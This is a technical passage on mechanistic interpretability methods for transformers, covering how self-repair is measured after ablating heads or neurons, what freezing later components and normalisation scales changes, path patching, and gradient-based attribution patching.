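Gupta and colleagues average the direct effect removed and the remaining loss separately, then calculate the percentage from those averages instead of dividing on each prompt. This gives 0.8 ÷ 1.51, or 53%, for the three invented tokens, and 108% at 410M and 32% at 12B for the Pythia models above. A single tiny direct effect can no longer dominate the result, but the method still fails if positive and negative direct effects average to nearly zero, and it hides the variation between prompts.

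### The compensatory effect

McGrath and colleagues call their sum of the changes in later layers' direct effects the compensatory effect. For an ablated attention layer at depth $k$, it is

$$\mathrm{CE}_k = \sum_{l>k}\Delta\mathrm{DE}(\text{attention}_l) + \sum_{l\ge k}\Delta\mathrm{DE}(\text{MLP}_l).$$

The MLP sum begins at layer $k$ because the MLP comes after attention within each layer of their model. The same sum works for a single head if it includes every later component.

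The compensatory effect is the sum of the first two terms of Rushing and Nanda's split, without the normalisation term. Computing it requires the output of each later layer in both runs, whereas the self-repair total requires only the changes in the logit and the head's direct effect. The compensatory effect also shows which layers responded, but it is always zero for a component followed only by normalisation, such as a last-layer head in Pythia-1B, even when rescaling restores part of the lost logit.

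This measure can also be misleading for early components, because ablating an early layer disrupts many later ones, and the sum then mixes compensation with the loss of information those layers needed. McGrath and colleagues fitted a regression line to the direct and compensatory effects, which is less sensitive than a percentage to prompts where the direct effect is near zero. A slope of 0.7 would mean that each additional logit of direct effect came with 0.7 more logits of compensation.

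In *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) use a maximum instead of a sum. They zero-ablate a layer and measure how much support for the right token rises at each later layer, averaged over examples. Their score is the largest rise across all pairs of ablated and later layers. They repeat the procedure for single heads. The maximum can detect a strong response that a sum would hide, but it ignores layers where support falls, so a high score doesn't show that the model recovered much of the loss at the output.

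### The ratio of direct to total effect

In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) use a simpler diagnostic, the ratio of the size of a component's direct effect to the size of its total effect. Head H in the toy example has a ratio of 1.0 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3. A high ratio suggests that later changes cancel much of the direct effect.

They used this ratio to investigate neurons in Pythia-12B that a fast gradient-based method had wrongly scored as unimportant. The test compared a prompt about Barcelona and Spain with one about Beijing and China. Three of the most seriously misjudged neurons had ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The median among neurons with any direct effect was 0.77, so the first two ratios were unusually high, which fits the explanation that direct and indirect effects were cancelling.

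The ratio cannot detect cancellation between different indirect routes to the output. Any cancellation for the third neuron must have been of this kind, because the neuron had no direct effect. A component at an earlier position in the text also has no direct effect, so it always scores zero. Kramár and colleagues therefore restrict the diagnostic to components with a direct connection to the output.

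The ratio also discards the sign, because it uses absolute values. The table compares the measures on H, on G (the earlier example of a head that only supplies a signal to others) and on three more invented cases. The normalisation scale changes only in the third row.

| Component | Direct effect | Total effect | Self-repair | Compensatory effect | Direct ÷ total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 3.3 |
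| G | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Last-layer head | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Partly repaired head | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 5 |
| Overcorrected head | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 5 |

The last two heads have the same ratio, although ablating one lowers the logit and ablating the other raises it. The ratio also becomes very large as the total effect approaches zero, as it does when repair is nearly complete. The ratio is useful for finding components to examine further, but poor for estimating how much repair they receive.

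Kramár and colleagues also used the negative log probability of the right answer, which depends on every token's logit. Their ratios are therefore not directly comparable with ratios calculated from a single logit or a logit difference.

### What to report for each component

The most useful summary reports self-repair, the direct effect and the total effect in logits, with their signs. A repair of 0.1 logits fully offsets the loss of a head that contributes 0.1, but only 5% of the loss of one that contributes 2. Readers can calculate this percentage from the logit values, but not the reverse.

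Because repair varies so much between tokens, researchers should report its distribution along with the average. A plot of direct effect against the change in the logit is the most informative. A shorter summary could give the median, the 10th and 90th percentiles, and the shares of tokens with breakage, partial repair and overcorrection. It should also state how the researchers selected the tokens, since results for the top 2% by direct effect can differ greatly from those for ordinary text.

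An interval around the average shows how precisely the researcher has estimated it. Gupta and colleagues calculate theirs by repeatedly resampling the prompt templates. Such intervals reflect variation between prompts but don't indicate whether another model trained the same way would give the same result.

Measured self-repair also depends on the type of ablation. For one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda found that zero ablation could raise the correct token's logit even when the head's direct effect was positive. Only the normalisation scale could change in response, so the apparent overcorrection came from how zero ablation changed the size of the residual stream. A reader who didn't know the ablation type could mistake this result for a later component compensating for the head.

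## What does freezing downstream components measure?

Freezing stops chosen later components from responding to an ablation, so a researcher can measure the loss when they don't compensate for it. Wang and colleagues use "freezing" to mean changing an early activation, then resetting a later one to the value it had on the same prompt before the change.

### The procedure

For one prompt and one ablated component, freezing takes four steps:

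1. Run the model normally and save every component's output.
2. Run the same prompt again, replacing the output of the component under study with zeros, an average or its output on another prompt.
3. During this second run, overwrite the output of each later component in a chosen set $F$ with its saved value, and let everything else respond.
4. Read the logit and subtract it from the original one.

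The result for component $i$ is

$$D_i(F) = \ell_t - \ell_t\big(\mathrm{do}(c_i=\tilde c_i,\ c_F=c_F^{\text{clean}})\big).$$

If $F$ is empty, this is the total effect. If $F$ contains every later component and the researcher also fixes the normalisation scale, it is the direct effect. The table shows these two cases and two partial freezes for head H from the toy example. H writes 1.0, a later eraser cancels 0.4 of it, and a backup is inactive while H is intact, so the intact logit is 0.6.

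| Frozen | H | Eraser | Backup | Logit | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Backup | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Eraser | 0 | −0.4 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| Both | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | 1.0 |

The frozen eraser still writes −0.4 even though the output it was offsetting is gone, which pushes the logit below zero. Freezing only the backup gives H's net contribution in the intact model, 0.6, while freezing both later components gives the full amount that H writes.

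Freezing only some later components can also produce a drop that is not between the total and direct effects. If one later component's loss cancels another's gain, the total and direct effects are equal. Freezing only the component that gains then makes the drop larger than either effect, which reveals the repair.

Freezing components one at a time can also miss repair. Suppose two backups can each supply 0.3, but the later one writes only if the earlier one has not. Freezing either alone causes no loss, because the other supplies the 0.3. The loss appears only when the researcher freezes both.

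### Path patching

Freezing a component blocks every route through it, while path patching works on single routes. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to trace the IOI circuit backwards from the logits. To measure how one head affects a chosen receiver, such as the final residual stream or another head's input, they run the model on an IOI prompt and on a version with three random names. They then rerun the IOI prompt with the head's output taken from the random-name version and all other heads frozen, and save the input the receiver would get. Finally, they run the IOI prompt again with this saved input given to the receiver and let everything after it respond.

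This procedure identified the four S-inhibition heads when the name movers' queries were used as receivers. A query is the part of an attention head's input that determines what the head attends to.

They recompute the MLPs and the normalisation, so their freeze is only partial. Their "direct effect" on the logits therefore includes routes through later MLPs. If the eraser in the toy example were an MLP and the backup were a head, their procedure would give 0.6 for H instead of 1.0.

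Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of routes. They start from the fact that a network with residual connections can be written out as a sum over routes. For two layers $f_0$ and $f_1$, the output is

$$G(x) = f_1\big(f_0(x)+x\big) + f_0(x) + x .$$

The input $x$ appears four times, once for each route to the output. Giving each appearance its own copy produces

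$$G_T(x_0,x_1,x_2,x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3)+x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0 .$$

To test the route through $f_0$ and then $f_1$, the researcher feeds a different input into $x_3$ and the original input into the other three. This freezes every other route. The layer $f_0$ now has two values at once, an altered one passed to $f_1$ and the original one passed directly to the output.

In the toy example, H reaches the logit by three routes. Removing H's output only from the direct route lowers the logit by 1.0. Removing it only from what the eraser reads raises the logit by 0.4, because H's contribution remains and the eraser no longer opposes it. Removing it only from what the backup reads raises the logit by 0.3. These changes sum to a drop of 0.3, which is the total effect. In a real model, the routes may interact, so the sum may not match the total effect.

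Route-level tests can show that the same information travels by more than one path. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied two induction heads in the second layer of a small attention-only model. They tested the simplest hypothesis, that these heads read the token they copy directly from its embedding. Keeping only that route into the part of the heads' input that supplies what they copy explained 64% of the heads' effect on the loss. Adding routes through first-layer heads at the same position raised this to 86%. Blocking the embedding route alone could therefore understate how much the induction heads depend on the token.

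Testing several routes together can still hide erasure. If a later component cancels everything an earlier one writes, changing the direct route and the route through the later component at the same time leaves the output unchanged. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues accept that their method treats a set of routes as unimportant if the routes cancel on the tested data.

### Finding out which heads do the repairing

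If freezing a later head makes an ablation more damaging, that head was helping to repair it. Gong and colleagues turn this into a score. For a removed set of heads $S$, a later head $u$ and a measure of performance $m$,

$$\text{repair}(u\mid S) = m(\text{ablate } S) - m(\text{ablate } S,\ \text{freeze } u).$$

For H in the toy example, the backup scores 0.3 and the eraser 0.4. The score doesn't require a list of known backups, so Gong and colleagues could also calculate it after removing S-inhibition, induction or duplicate-token heads. For the last two, they measured how well the model continued a repeated random sequence, because these heads support that behaviour.

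They also froze heads in groups of eight on the IOI task, after zero-ablating the three name movers. The table shows how much further the logit difference falls when a group cannot respond. The values are means and standard deviations over four random seeds.

| Frozen group | Further loss | Documented backups in group |
|---|---|---|
| Documented backups | 0.57 ± 0.09 | 8 |
| Top eight by conditional co-ablation | 0.90 ± 0.07 | 4 |
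| Top eight by co-activation | 1.97 ± 0.06 | 3 |
| Top eight by a gradient-based score | 1.36 ± 0.03 | 0 |
| Random heads | 0.27 ± 0.37 | 0.25 |

Gong and colleagues' own method, conditional co-ablation, favours heads whose ablation has a larger effect once the name movers are removed. Co-activation picks heads whose output grows and shrinks with the name movers' output in the intact model.

The comparison with random heads is weak because their losses vary so much that 0.57 is less than one standard deviation above their mean. A second group of backups has a better control. Gong and colleagues chose these five heads without looking at what happens after ablation. The heads attend to the right name and can copy it, but contribute little in the intact model, and three of them are documented backups. The group's repair score was 0.51, compared with 0.13 for control heads from the same layers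 with similar effects in the intact model.

A large loss does not show that the frozen heads are backups. The gradient-based group contains none of the eight documented backups, yet freezing it causes more than twice the loss of freezing all eight. One likely reason is that freezing also holds erasers at full strength. When Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how much their direct contribution rose after the ablation, the top eight repeatedly included the negative name mover 10.7, and freezing that group caused a loss of 1.62. Gong and colleagues therefore treat the loss as evidence that a group takes part in the repair, not as a measure of its share of the total.

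The documented backups' combined contribution rises by 1.11 after the ablation, but preventing them from responding causes a drop of only 0.57. Other components or the normalisation scale must make up most of the difference, much as the second of two backups takes over when the first is frozen.

Two of the eight, heads 9.0 and 9.7, cannot respond to this ablation. They are in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and the layer before 10.0, so they never read the altered stream. Their outputs are identical in both runs, so freezing them changes nothing. Any rise in their measured contribution must come from a change in the normalisation scale.

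### Frozen attention in attribution graphs

Researchers also freeze parts of a model to make it easier to describe, without ablating anything. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) do this for Anthropic's attribution graphs, which trace how a model reaches its answer on one prompt. They replace the MLPs with a trained substitute made of "features", units that tend to respond to recognisable concepts, and add a correction for the substitute's errors. They then freeze the attention patterns (how much weight each head gives to each position) and the normalisation denominators at their values on that prompt.

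With these fixed, each feature affects later features linearly. Each arrow's weight in the graph is the earlier feature's activation times a constant, and the weights of all the arrows into a feature add up to its input. Without the freeze, one feature's influence on another would depend on activity in the rest of the model, and the input could not be written as this sum.

Because attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows what information attention moved between positions but not why the heads attended there. On the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model continues with "DAG". The graph has clear paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but almost nothing from "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" matters mainly through its influence on attention patterns. Their follow-up experiments cannot test this because they change features while keeping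 attention at its original values.

A graph of the IOI task would have the same gap. It could show information about "Mary" moving to the last position, but not how the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers towards "Mary".

Freezing attention patterns would also remove much of the self-repair in that task. Ablating a name mover at the last position leaves the residual stream at earlier positions unchanged, so it can affect a later head that reads "Mary" from an earlier position only by changing how much that head attends there. This is how the negative name movers change: they stop attending preferentially to "Mary" when they no longer receive the name movers' output. With attention frozen, they would keep lowering the logit for "Mary" almost as much as before. For such an ablation, freezing attention patterns is nearly the same as freezing the later heads entirely.

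Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the simplified model and the real one to measure how much the two differ. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions. The differences grew from layer to layer, especially in the size of the effects, and the researchers suspect that the missing normalisation denominators are the cause. An attribution graph is therefore more reliable for identifying which features support an answer than for estimating how much the answer would change without them.

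Later work tries to fill in the missing part by explaining why each head attends where it does. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds this information to the graphs. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) builds its circuit-tracing method, ACC++, around the same question.

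### Freezing also blocks useful work

Later components also use the output of earlier ones, so freezing them hides how an ablation would disrupt what they do. In the toy example, head G only gives H and the backup the information about which name to copy, so ablating G with everything frozen does not change the model's output.

Freezing only the components that perform the repair avoids this problem in the toy example. With just the backup frozen, ablating either H or G lowers the logit by 0.6, so H is no longer underrated and G keeps its full score.

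Real components are harder to sort because the documented backups already contribute something in the intact model, probably with help from the S-inhibition heads' signal. If a researcher froze the backups while ablating the S-inhibition heads, the backups would keep making that contribution without the signal, and the ablation would look less harmful than it is. Freezing the backups only when ablating name movers would avoid this, but the scores for name movers and S-inhibition heads would then measure different things.

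### Freezing creates unnatural states

A frozen run can combine activations that no prompt would produce together. In the toy example, the backup stays inactive although H is missing, and the eraser still counteracts an output that isn't there. One could object that the model's behaviour in such a state reveals little about how it normally works.

This objection is weak against a full freeze, because every later component keeps its saved output and none of them processes the altered stream. The calculation only removes one term from a sum, so the result is exact even if the model could never reach that state.

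Partial freezes are less reliable because the components left free receive a mixture of original and altered outputs, and may respond in ways they never would on real text. Zero ablation has a similar problem. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues prefer to replace activations with ones from a prompt as close to the original as possible, which keeps them nearer their usual range. This should also help with partial freezes, although it cannot make the frozen and altered parts consistent with each other.

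### When later heads erase what a head wrote

A full freeze with zero ablation gives the same number as direct logit attribution, a common method that converts a component's output directly into logits. Both methods treat that output as if it reached the end of the model unchanged.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a head for which this is badly wrong. They studied GELU-4L, a four-layer model with 512 entries in its residual stream. Elhage and colleagues had speculated that some components perform "memory management", clearing away earlier outputs to make room in the stream for new ones. To look for this, Janiak and colleagues measured how much of a component's output $b$ remains in a later state $a$ of the stream:

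$$\mathrm{PR}(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert^2}.$$

A value of 1 means that the output is still fully present, and 0 means that none of it remains.

For head 0.2, the ratio stayed near 1 until the attention heads in layer 2, where it fell to 0.12. Six of that layer's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91% of head 0.2's output. To check that they were responding to this output, the researchers hid it from the part of the six heads' input that determines what they copy. The ratio after layer 2 was then 0.91, so most of the removal depended on the heads receiving head 0.2's output.

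The erasure also affects the logits. Janiak and colleagues measured the difference in logits between the model's top two predictions on samples of its training data. The six heads reduced this difference by about 0.61 for each logit that head 0.2 appeared to add to it.

They then built four prompts on which direct logit attribution gives the head a large role. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". The head seemed to push the model towards "bottom" over "top", but it did so almost equally when the researchers replaced its input with any of 300 unrelated texts, so this push cannot be a response to the cupboard prompt. Four other heads with high direct logit attribution lost much of their apparent effect under the same test.

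Janiak and colleagues searched for tokens that would produce this result and studied one head in one small model, so the example shows that direct logit attribution can fail this way but not how often it does.

Resample ablation excludes any constant contribution the head makes to the logit difference. If the head adds 0.8 on both the original text and the replacement text, its direct effect is zero under resample ablation but 0.8 under zero ablation. As a similar safeguard, Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging over prompts with different right answers, so that a constant preference for "bottom" helps on some prompts and hurts on others.

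Neither remedy helps when a head's output varies with the prompt and later components erase part of it each time, as the negative name movers do to the name movers. With all downstream components frozen, the importance estimate still includes everything such a head writes. To measure what remains after the erasure, a researcher has to freeze the backup components and let the erasing ones respond, which requires knowing which components play each role.

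## What does freezing the normalisation scale change?

Freezing the normalisation scale at its original value removes one form of self-repair. Ablating a component usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the model divides what is left by a smaller scale. The logit then falls by less than the component's direct effect, even if no later component changes its output.

### How a smaller scale restores part of the logit

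Rushing and Nanda derive the size of the effect for a head followed only by the final normalisation. Let $S$ be the scale in the original run and $S'$ the scale after the ablation. The original logit is $\ell = r\cdot w/S$, where $r$ is the final residual stream and $w$ is the direction that raises the right token's logit. If the ablation changes the head's output by $\Delta c$, the new logit is

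$$\ell' = \frac{(r+\Delta c)\cdot w}{S'} = \frac{S}{S'}\big(\ell + \Delta\mathrm{DE}\big),$$

where $\Delta\mathrm{DE} = \Delta c\cdot w/S$ is the change in the head's direct effect at the original scale. Subtracting $\ell$ gives

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\ell + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}.$$

The first term is the boost to the existing logit, and the second is the lost direct effect, which the new scale also enlarges slightly. Freezing the scale sets $S' = S$, so only $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ remains.

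Suppose the logit is 10, the scale ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, and the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5. The logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, so the 2% change in scale restores 0.19, or 38% of the direct effect.

That 0.19 is 2% of the 9.5 logits that remain after the ablation, so the amount restored depends mostly on what the other components contribute. The table keeps the ratio at 1.02 and varies the other two numbers.

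| Original logit | Direct effect removed | Change in logit | Self-repair | Share of direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | −1.84 | 0.16 | 8% |
| 10 | 0.5 | −0.31 | 0.19 | 38% |
| 10 | 0.1 | +0.10 | 0.20 | 198% |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.45 | 0.05 | 10% |
| −4 | 0.5 | −0.59 | −0.09 | −18% |

In the third row, the logit rises after the ablation, which looks like overcorrection by a later component, although none responded. In practice, a head with such a small direct effect may also change the scale less. A smaller scale increases the size of both positive and negative logits, so the negative logit in the last row becomes more negative, which adds to the loss.

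If later components do respond, the same formula holds with $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ replaced by the summed changes in every component's direct effect.

### What centred logits and logit differences cancel

Raw logits can include a large offset shared by every token. Suppose the correct token's logit is −30 and the average over the vocabulary is −40. Multiplying both by a ratio of 1.02 gives −30.6 and −40.8. The token's raw logit has fallen by 0.6, but its lead over the average has grown from 10 to 10.2. Centring the logits, as Rushing and Nanda do, removes the common shift and keeps the 0.2 increase.

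Rescaling adds $(S/S'-1)(\ell_a-\ell_b)$ to the logit difference between tokens $a$ and $b$. This term is zero when the two logits are equal and small when they are close. GPT-2 small's average logit difference on the IOI task is 3.56, so a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02 adds about 0.07. The same ratio adds 0.2 to a difference of 10.

The final normalisation scale affects probabilities and the loss, but apart from any constant offsets it cannot change which token ranks first, because it divides all logits by the same positive number. A researcher who counts how often an ablation changes the model's top answer can therefore largely ignore the scale.

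### Why ablation usually shrinks the stream

Let $c$ be the head's output, $\tilde c$ its replacement and $q$ the rest of the final stream. If nothing else responds, the squared length of the stream changes by

$$\lVert q+\tilde c\rVert^2-\lVert q+c\rVert^2 = 2\,q\cdot(\tilde c-c)+\lVert\tilde c\rVert^2-\lVert c\rVert^2 .$$

For LayerNorm, the same formula applies after subtracting each vector's mean.

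Rushing and Nanda suggest that a head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so $q\cdot c$ is positive. This should be especially common when the head strongly promotes the right token, because other components are probably promoting it too. An unrelated replacement doesn't share that alignment, so substituting it makes the stream shorter.

Zero ablation also removes the squared length of the head's output, $\lVert c\rVert^2$, without replacing it. Resample ablation inserts another output from the same head, usually of similar length, so the last two terms roughly cancel. A mean output tends to be shorter than a typical one because the parts that vary between prompts average out, but it keeps any constant part that aligns with the residual stream.

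Rushing and Nanda's measurements for head 11.2 in Pythia-160M fit this account. They ablated the head on a million tokens and examined the 2% where its direct effect was largest. The scale ratio exceeded 1, meaning the stream shrank, on 90.66% of those tokens with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. These percentages don't measure how much it shrank.

In a test that didn't select tokens by direct effect, zero-ablating another last-layer head in the same model, 11.0, reduced the length of the stream by around 5%. This gives a ratio of about 1.05, enough to add 0.5 to a logit of 10. The gap between ablation types varies from head to head. In GPT-2 small, zero ablation changed the scale much more than the other types for head 11.3, but all three had similar effects for another head in that layer.

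### The 30% estimate

Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling restores around 30% of a head's direct effect. They clipped the percentage for each token, then averaged these percentages over the 2% of tokens where the direct effect is largest.

Filtering could bias the estimate in either direction. It tends to select tokens on which the head's output aligns with the rest of the stream, which raises the scale ratio, but it also tends to select tokens with large direct effects, which lower the percentage for a given ratio.

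Rushing and Nanda's calculation divides by the direct effect, but they also describe the result as up to around 30% of self-repair, which is a different quantity. For example, if all later changes together restore 60% of a direct effect and rescaling restores 30% of it, rescaling accounts for half of the self-repair.

Another measurement confirms that the final normalisation scale matters for individual heads. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) subtracted each GPT-2 small head's output from the final residual stream and calculated how much the correct token's logit changed, first with the scale free and then with it frozen. Over 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the average difference between the two results was 49% of the average effect with the scale free (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%).

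They also fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 small to work without normalisation, replacing each scale with a constant, and the difference fell to zero. In a control model that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept LayerNorm, the difference was 58%, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the improvement.

The 49% shows that freezing the scale can greatly change a head's score, but it is not an estimate of self-repair. It averages the absolute difference, so increases in loss from rescaling count as much as reductions. The formula also uses uncentred logits, so part of the difference may be a shift shared by all the logits, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

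### The 4.5% estimate

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* reports that rescaling explains at most 4.5% of the compensation it examined. The models judged whether statements were true or false, and each statement had a partner with the opposite answer. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for about half of the verdict. The researchers replaced those neurons' activations with the values from the partner statement, then moved them up to four times as far in the same direction. They measured how this changed later neurons' contributions to the gap between the "true" and "false" logits.

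If only the normalisation scale had changed, from $S$ to $S'$, a later neuron's contribution $E$ would have become $(S/S')E$, a change of $(S/S'-1)E$. One neuron in Qwen2.5-7B originally opposed the right verdict on true statements, with a contribution of −2.86. Under the strongest intervention, its contribution rose by 6.94. The residual stream had grown, making $S/S'$ 0.890, so rescaling alone would have raised the contribution by 0.11 × 2.86 = 0.31, or 4.5% of the observed rise.

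That was the largest share in 12 comparisons, which covered one neuron in each of three models. In six of the comparisons, rescaling would have moved the contribution in the wrong direction. The neurons' contributions also changed sign, from against the verdict to in favour of it, and rescaling cannot do that because it multiplies by a positive number. This is strong evidence that rescaling was not the cause of these neurons' response.

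### Why the two estimates differ

The table adds Gupta and colleagues' IOI results from the Pythia models, in which normalisation restored 0.05 to 0.12 of about 0.8 logits removed.

| Work | Intervention | Quantity measured | Share due to rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing and Nanda | Resample ablation of one head | Right token's centred logit | About 30% of the direct effect |
| Gupta and colleagues | Zero ablation of several heads | Logit difference | 6% to 15% of the direct effect |
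| *Every Ablation Is a Dose* | Swap of one or two neurons | One later neuron's contribution | At most 4.5% of its change |

Much of the gap between 30% and 4.5% probably arises because the two figures measure different quantities. Rushing and Nanda measure the effect of the scale on the whole remaining logit, while the 4.5% figure covers its effect on one neuron's contribution. On true statements in Llama-3-8B, the strongest intervention produced a ratio of 1.157. That would add 1.57 to a remaining logit of 10, but it changes a neuron's contribution of −0.04 by only −0.006.

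The type of intervention matters too. A swap replaces a signal with one for the opposite answer, and when the researchers enlarged the swap, the inserted signal could be longer than the original. In Gemma and Qwen, the residual stream grew on true statements as the swap became stronger. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* therefore does not extend its conclusion to deletions, and it recommends freezing the scale as a control for them.

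The task also affects the result, through the size of the removed contribution relative to the whole score. If no later component responds, the share that rescaling restores is

$$\Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\Big(\frac{\ell}{d}-1\Big),$$

where $d$ is the direct effect removed. The share is largest when a component makes a small contribution to a large logit. In the true/false task, the ordinary swap in Llama-3-8B lowered the gap on true statements by more than 2 logits, to 1.44, with a ratio of 1.023. At the original scale, the remaining gap would have been about 1.41. Rescaling supplied only about 0.03, or less than 2% of the loss, even when measured on the whole gap.

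The experiments also differ in depth. Rushing and Nanda's sample includes last-layer heads in models where only normalisation can respond to them. In the true/false task, many layers follow the neurons, and the responses of those layers also change the size of the residual stream. Because the experiments differ in all these ways, they can't show how much each difference contributes. But the two estimates don't conflict, since rescaling can restore a sizeable part of a logit while explaining little of how any one later neuron responds.

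### How frozen scales improve the search for backups

Gong and colleagues froze the normalisation scales to test whether rescaling had distorted conditional co-ablation, which ranks heads by how much their ablation effect grows when the name movers are missing. They scored the ranking by AUC, the probability that a random documented backup head ranks above a random other head.

Freezing the scale raised the AUC from 0.941 to 0.983. The 8 documented backups and 133 other heads form 1,064 pairs of one backup and one other head, and the number of wrongly ordered pairs fell from about 63 to about 18.

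| Scales | AUC | Mean growth, backups | Mean growth, other heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.941 | 0.076 | −0.001 |
| Frozen | 0.983 | 0.062 | −0.030 |

With the normalisation scale frozen, the backups kept 81% of their growth, so most of it did not depend on rescaling. The other heads' average fell by about twice as much, which made the backups easier to distinguish. Rescaling can raise a head's score even if the head does nothing new, because it enlarges every effect on the logits. The score squares those effects, so a final-scale ratio of 1.02 raises it by about 4%.

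Gong and colleagues used zero ablation for these results. Switching to mean ablation without freezing anything raised the AUC to 0.974, and switching to resample ablation raised it to 0.961. This fits the evidence that zero ablation disturbs the scale most, although the types of ablation also differ in other ways.

AUC depends only on the order of the heads, so the improvement in AUC does not estimate how much self-repair comes from rescaling. When many heads have similar scores, a small distortion can reorder them and change AUC a great deal.

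### Freezing one scale or all of them

GPT-2 small has 25 LayerNorms: one before each of its 12 attention layers, one before each of its 12 MLPs, and one before the unembedding. Gong and colleagues froze all of them, but the formula above concerns only the last one.

Freezing the final scale stops rescaling only where the model converts the residual stream into logits. Later components still receive inputs that the earlier LayerNorms have rescaled. Suppose a neuron in a later MLP reads a direction to which the ablated head wrote nothing. If the scale before that MLP falls by 2%, the neuron's input still rises by about 2%, and its output may change. A later head can also attend more sharply to a token because its input has grown. Rushing and Nanda attribute these responses to the MLP or the head, not to normalisation.

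Baroni and colleagues point out that the scale links each component to almost every later one. Freezing every scale cuts those links but leaves later components free to respond to the missing information, so it is an intermediate step between freezing only the final scale and freezing all later components. Freezing the final scale is enough to measure a head's direct effect when all later outputs are already frozen. A researcher who wants to know whether a backup responds to the missing name or only to a smaller stream must freeze the earlier scales too.

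Mean subtraction in LayerNorm is linear and cannot amplify the remaining contributions. When Gong and colleagues froze the mean as well, the AUC was 0.978, slightly lower than when they froze only the scales.

### Is rescaling an artefact?

Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that models had some mechanism for repairing themselves. They came to see the part of self-repair due to normalisation as a side effect of how ablation changes the size of the residual stream, and they suggest freezing the normalisation scale or avoiding zero ablation.

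But some neurons work by changing the scale. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studies "entropy neurons" in the final MLP layer. These neurons write large outputs in directions that the unembedding maps almost to zero (about a dozen of the 768 directions in GPT-2 small). The outputs barely affect the logits directly, but they increase the residual stream's norm and therefore the scale. This moves all the logits closer together, so the model becomes less confident without much change in which token it ranks highest.

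Stolfo and colleagues mean-ablated six entropy neurons and 100 random neurons in GPT-2 small on 25,600 tokens, and measured the change in loss with the final normalisation scale free to change and with it frozen. Freezing the scale made no significant difference for the random neurons, but it made the effect of ablating the entropy neurons much smaller, in some cases a small fraction of the full effect. Freezing the scale would therefore make these neurons look nearly useless. They also found entropy neurons in several other model families, including in a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model.

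Results from models without normalisation support the same explanation. Baroni and colleagues found that ablating the three strongest such neurons raised the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm. Removing LayerNorm also made the model overconfident, and the average entropy of its predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Across the four sizes of GPT-2, removing normalisation raised the loss on filtered text by only 0.03 to 0.10. Most of these models' predictions do not require a scale that varies with the input, although their confidence partly depends on it.

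Whether to freeze the scale therefore depends on what the researcher wants to know. Freezing is appropriate for estimating how strongly a name mover promotes "Mary", because the stream shrinks as a by-product of removing the head. It is inappropriate for judging an entropy neuron, whose main effect passes through the scale. When a component's function is unknown, a researcher can ablate it with the final scale free and then frozen, and report both results in logits. A large difference shows that the scale contributes to the ablation's effect, but not whether the model normally uses it that way. To find out, the researcher would need to check whether the component's ordinary activity changes the scale on real text, and whether that change improves the model's predictions.

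## Can gradient-based importance scores be corrected?

Measuring effects by ablation takes a separate run of the model for every component. On a 1,024-token prompt, Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neurons to test, counting each position separately. Researchers therefore often use gradients to estimate the ablation effects of all components at once. These estimates include some of the self-repair that an ablation would trigger, and they also have approximation errors. Several methods reduce these errors, but making the scores more accurate for ablating one component may make them less accurate for ablating several together.

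### Attribution patching

A gradient measures how fast the logit changes when a component's output begins to change. Attribution patching multiplies this rate by the whole change that an ablation would make:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{TE}}_i=(c_i-\tilde c_i)\cdot\frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial c_i}.$$

This is a first-order estimate of the total effect, because it assumes the logit keeps changing at its initial rate. Kramár and colleagues take the replacement $\tilde c_i$ from a second prompt, so the method needs a forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass to compute the gradients for every component.

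The gradient sums the contributions of all routes from the component to the logit. The direct route contributes $w_t/\sigma(r)$, so its part of the estimate equals the direct effect exactly. The other routes run through later components and the normalisation scale. Their part estimates how the rest of the model would respond, and it accounts for all of the error.

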